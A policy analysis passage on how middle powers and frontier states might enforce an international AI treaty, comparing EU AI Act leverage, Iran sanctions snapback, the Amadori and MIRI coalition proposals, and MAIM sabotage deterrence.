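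China can also restrict rare earths, metals whose refining it dominates. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign products containing even small amounts of them, modelled partly on the American rules, then postponed most of the controls for a year under a truce with Washington. The Netherlands alone is too small a market to get such a truce. It might do better if Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted at the same time, since a target could not easily replace all four. They have some practice at coordinating. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that American equipment controls were apparently an attempt to match Dutch and Japanese ones. But Washington organised that coordination, and the four would have to coordinate without it if the United States were the violator.

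### Access to the European market

The European Union has few chokepoints outside the Netherlands, but it has a market of about 450 million people. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will.

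A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, about 4% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A developer in a race might treat that as a business expense. Exclusion from the European market would hurt more. If Europe supplied a fifth of the company's revenue, it would lose $10 billion a year, and investors would probably worry that other countries would follow.

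The Commission has relied mainly on cooperation so far. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. As of early December 2026 there seems to be no public record of the Commission fining a frontier developer under the new powers or ordering a model off the market. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission took two years to fine Elon Musk's X €120 million under an older law on online platforms.

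The United States responded to that fine within three weeks by barring a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from entering the country. In June 2025, Donald Trump had put stronger pressure on Canada by breaking off trade talks over its tax on digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has a legal instrument for answering economic coercion with restrictions on trade, services and investment. It requires a qualified majority of member states rather than unanimity, but the EU seems never to have used it.

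A national regulator can act faster on a narrower question. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with better privacy information and an age check. One middle power had changed a frontier company's behaviour in a month, but these changes were easy for OpenAI to make, and giving up its next model would be much harder.

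The AI Act also has limited reach over the violations that an AI treaty would most need to stop. It covers models that companies offer in Europe, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that secretly trained a model for its own intelligence agencies would lose no European sales. Excluding American services would also hurt Europeans, because American companies supply about 70% of the European cloud market. The threat of exclusion is therefore more credible against one company with several competitors than against a frontier state's whole industry.

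### Sanctions and the Iranian precedent

In August 2025 three middle powers triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran over the opposition of Russia and China. An unusual clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement let any party notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto normally protects the accused state, but here any permanent member could use its veto to block that vote and let the sanctions return.

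France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members supported continuing sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The EU then restored its own measures, including a ban on importing Iranian oil. The procedure took a month and worked as its designers had intended.

The European action to bring back sanctions did not restore inspections. Iran said that its recent agreement to readmit inspectors no longer applied, and formally ended it in November 2025. Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions invalid, and China kept buying most of Iran's exported oil. Iran's currency fell to new lows, but American sanctions had been damaging the economy for years, so it is hard to tell how much the European action added.

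An AI treaty could copy the reversed vote by having penalties begin a fixed time after the inspectorate reported a violation, unless a large majority of members agreed to stop them. A small government would no longer have to persuade a council to act, and no single state could block the penalty. But as the Iranian case also shows, a major economy may not carry out sanctions even when it is legally required to.

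Europe also had little trade to lose by sanctioning Iran. EU trade in goods with Iran was under €5 billion a year, compared with more than €700 billion with China. Russia is a closer precedent, because it has nuclear weapons and European countries gave up a lot of cheap gas when they sanctioned it after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. More than four years of sanctions have raised the cost of the war but have not ended it. The United States joined those sanctions, and Russia's economy is only about an eighth the size of China's.

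### A treaty among middle powers

Alex Amadori and colleagues propose combining these measures in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025). A middle power that can't compete in AI or restrain the frontier states on its own may feel forced to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". They propose instead that middle powers form a coalition to press all other states, including both frontier states, to accept a verification system like the one in MIRI's draft.

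Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside the verification system, members would increase the penalties as the research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which acts triggered which penalties, and impose them together so that the target could not single out one member. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

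The treaty would take effect once its members together had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a signatory would face none of the consequences of confronting a superpower. Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow after that because staying outside would become more expensive as more countries joined. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

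The population condition is much harder to meet than the economic one. On rough 2025 figures, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of world output but less than 10% of world population. To meet the population condition, they would need to be joined by India, or by several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The 20 countries that signed the September 2026 Call at its launch have about 15% of world output and 6% of world population, and the Call does not commit them to anything.

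**Free riding.** Every state benefits if an embargo stops a dangerous project, but only the states that join lose trade. Suppose success is worth 50 to a member, which loses 1 by taking part and raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The member then gains only 0.5 from its own participation, so it does better to leave. A penalty of 0.6 for leaving would make staying the better choice, because 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 1. Trade restrictions on outsiders could supply that penalty once the coalition is large, but they would be too weak early on. The 20% thresholds only partly solve this, since most of the world economy is still outside a coalition that has just passed them.

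The target could also bargain with members individually. The United States might promise Canada lower tariffs if it left, or threaten South Korea with higher ones if it stayed. Sharing the costs of retaliation among members would help Canada only if the others could replace a market that takes about 70% of its exports. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that their first version does not address this kind of bilateral pressure. They suggest heavy penalties for defectors, and argue that governments would hold firm if they believed superintelligence could end their independence. That belief would have to be widespread among their leaders, and there is little sign of it yet. The September Call, for instance, does not describe superintelligence as an existential threat to the states that signed it.

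**Dependence on American technology and protection.** In a confrontation with the United States, a member would have to keep its hospitals, banks and ministries running on American software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Several European institutions still began looking for replacements, though switching takes years. Germany and Japan also depend on the United States for nuclear protection, and the week in which Ukraine lost American intelligence showed how quickly Washington can withdraw support. These governments might join an embargo of China if Washington approved, but an embargo of the United States could leave them without a protector.

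Amadori and colleagues think diplomacy and trade may be enough if the coalition forms early, but they warn that a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence could accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of permanent victory. Even full isolation might then fail to deter it, because the expected gain would exceed any penalty the coalition could impose. If each of the four stages of economic penalties lasted three months, a developer could finish three 100-day training runs before the last stage ended. Frontier companies already use AI for part of their own research, so the early period in which this treaty would work best may be passing.

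The first stage could still be useful on its own. The EU, Canada and a few others could jointly require proof of compliance before allowing AI services into their markets, at a cost their voters might accept. The later stages seem much less credible, and a superpower would probably recognize that.

### A coalition led by the frontier states

MIRI's proposal avoids most of these problems by starting with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect those two countries to get nearly all the others to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Less capable states would mostly be the ones pressured.

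The coalition's main strength against outsiders would be its control of chips. If a country could not buy new chips, its existing ones would wear out and become obsolete. In an online explanation of how the agreement would treat non-members, MIRI describes escalating responses to any country, member or not, that credibly moved towards superintelligence, from sanctions to cyber operations and the seizure or disabling of hardware. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing for permitted uses, and poorer members would also get technical help. The founding members would bear most of the early cost of monitoring.

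MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a country that defies a norm. The examples are discouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The better argument is that North Korea could mine its own uranium, but no country outside the present supply chain can make leading AI chips. Denying a country the inputs it needs might therefore work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, until better algorithms let an outsider manage with fewer chips.

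The proposal is much weaker against the states that lead it. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI chips, and would still face penalties if it later raced for superintelligence. The coalition could plausibly impose this on Canada. But if the United States withdrew, only China would have comparable power, and the remaining members would face the same retaliation as the members of a middle-power treaty.

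MIRI also compares its coalition to a wartime alliance, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. On this view, the United States and China would cooperate because each feared superintelligence more than it feared the other. Such alliances between rivals tend to end when the threat does. This one would have to last for decades against a threat that many people in both governments doubt.

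The two proposals could come one after the other. In that case, a middle-power coalition would succeed by persuading the frontier states to take over most of the enforcement, but by then it would have given up much of its influence unless the bargain had given it seats on the council.

### Force and sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that frontier states will restrain each other by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. In their view, a state that saw a rival nearing control of superintelligence would regard this as a threat to its survival and try to disable the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, at worst, a physical attack on data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and say that it already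 describes the situation between the great powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough of their AI work to avoid panic. The rest of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, and to strengthen a country's own economy and military.

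Critics doubt that the analogy holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody agrees on what the last safe moment before superintelligence would look like. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival might miss a breakthrough that needed little compute, or attack because of a false alarm. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that mutual assured destruction gives each side a reason not to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on a willingness to strike before the other side succeeds. MIRI objects that some powerful people are so convinced they can win the race that no threat will deter them.

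Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always worked with uncertain boundaries, and that a very large project to automate AI research would be hard to hide from a competent intelligence service. This is a fair answer for the United States and China, but it helps middle powers less. The few with skilled cyber forces, such as Britain, would struggle to make a credible threat against a superpower's most heavily guarded project, and carrying out the threat once would lead the target to strengthen its defences.

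Past attacks on nuclear programmes are probably a poor guide to attacking a frontier state's AI programme, though their record seems more encouraging. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do little damage to the United States in return, and their programmes depended on a few specialised buildings. A frontier state has many data centres, most of which serve ordinary businesses, and can keep copies of a finished model in several places.

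Even these attacks had mixed results. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli raid led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme with more money and staff than before. After the 2025 attacks, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. This loss may be the most damaging consequence for a treaty that depends on verification, because an attack gives the target a reason to hide and an excuse to expel inspectors.

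The self-defence claim in the middle-power treaty would also face legal objections. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but a training run in another country is far from being one. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq. Treaty members could agree that dangerous AI research counts as an attack, but their agreement would not bind the state whose data centre they hit.

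A more relevant precedent is the US decision not to attack China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered a strike in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested a bomb the following month. The United States was far stronger than China and still judged the risk too great. China now has several hundred warheads, and most of the states that might want to stop a Chinese training run have no nuclear weapons.
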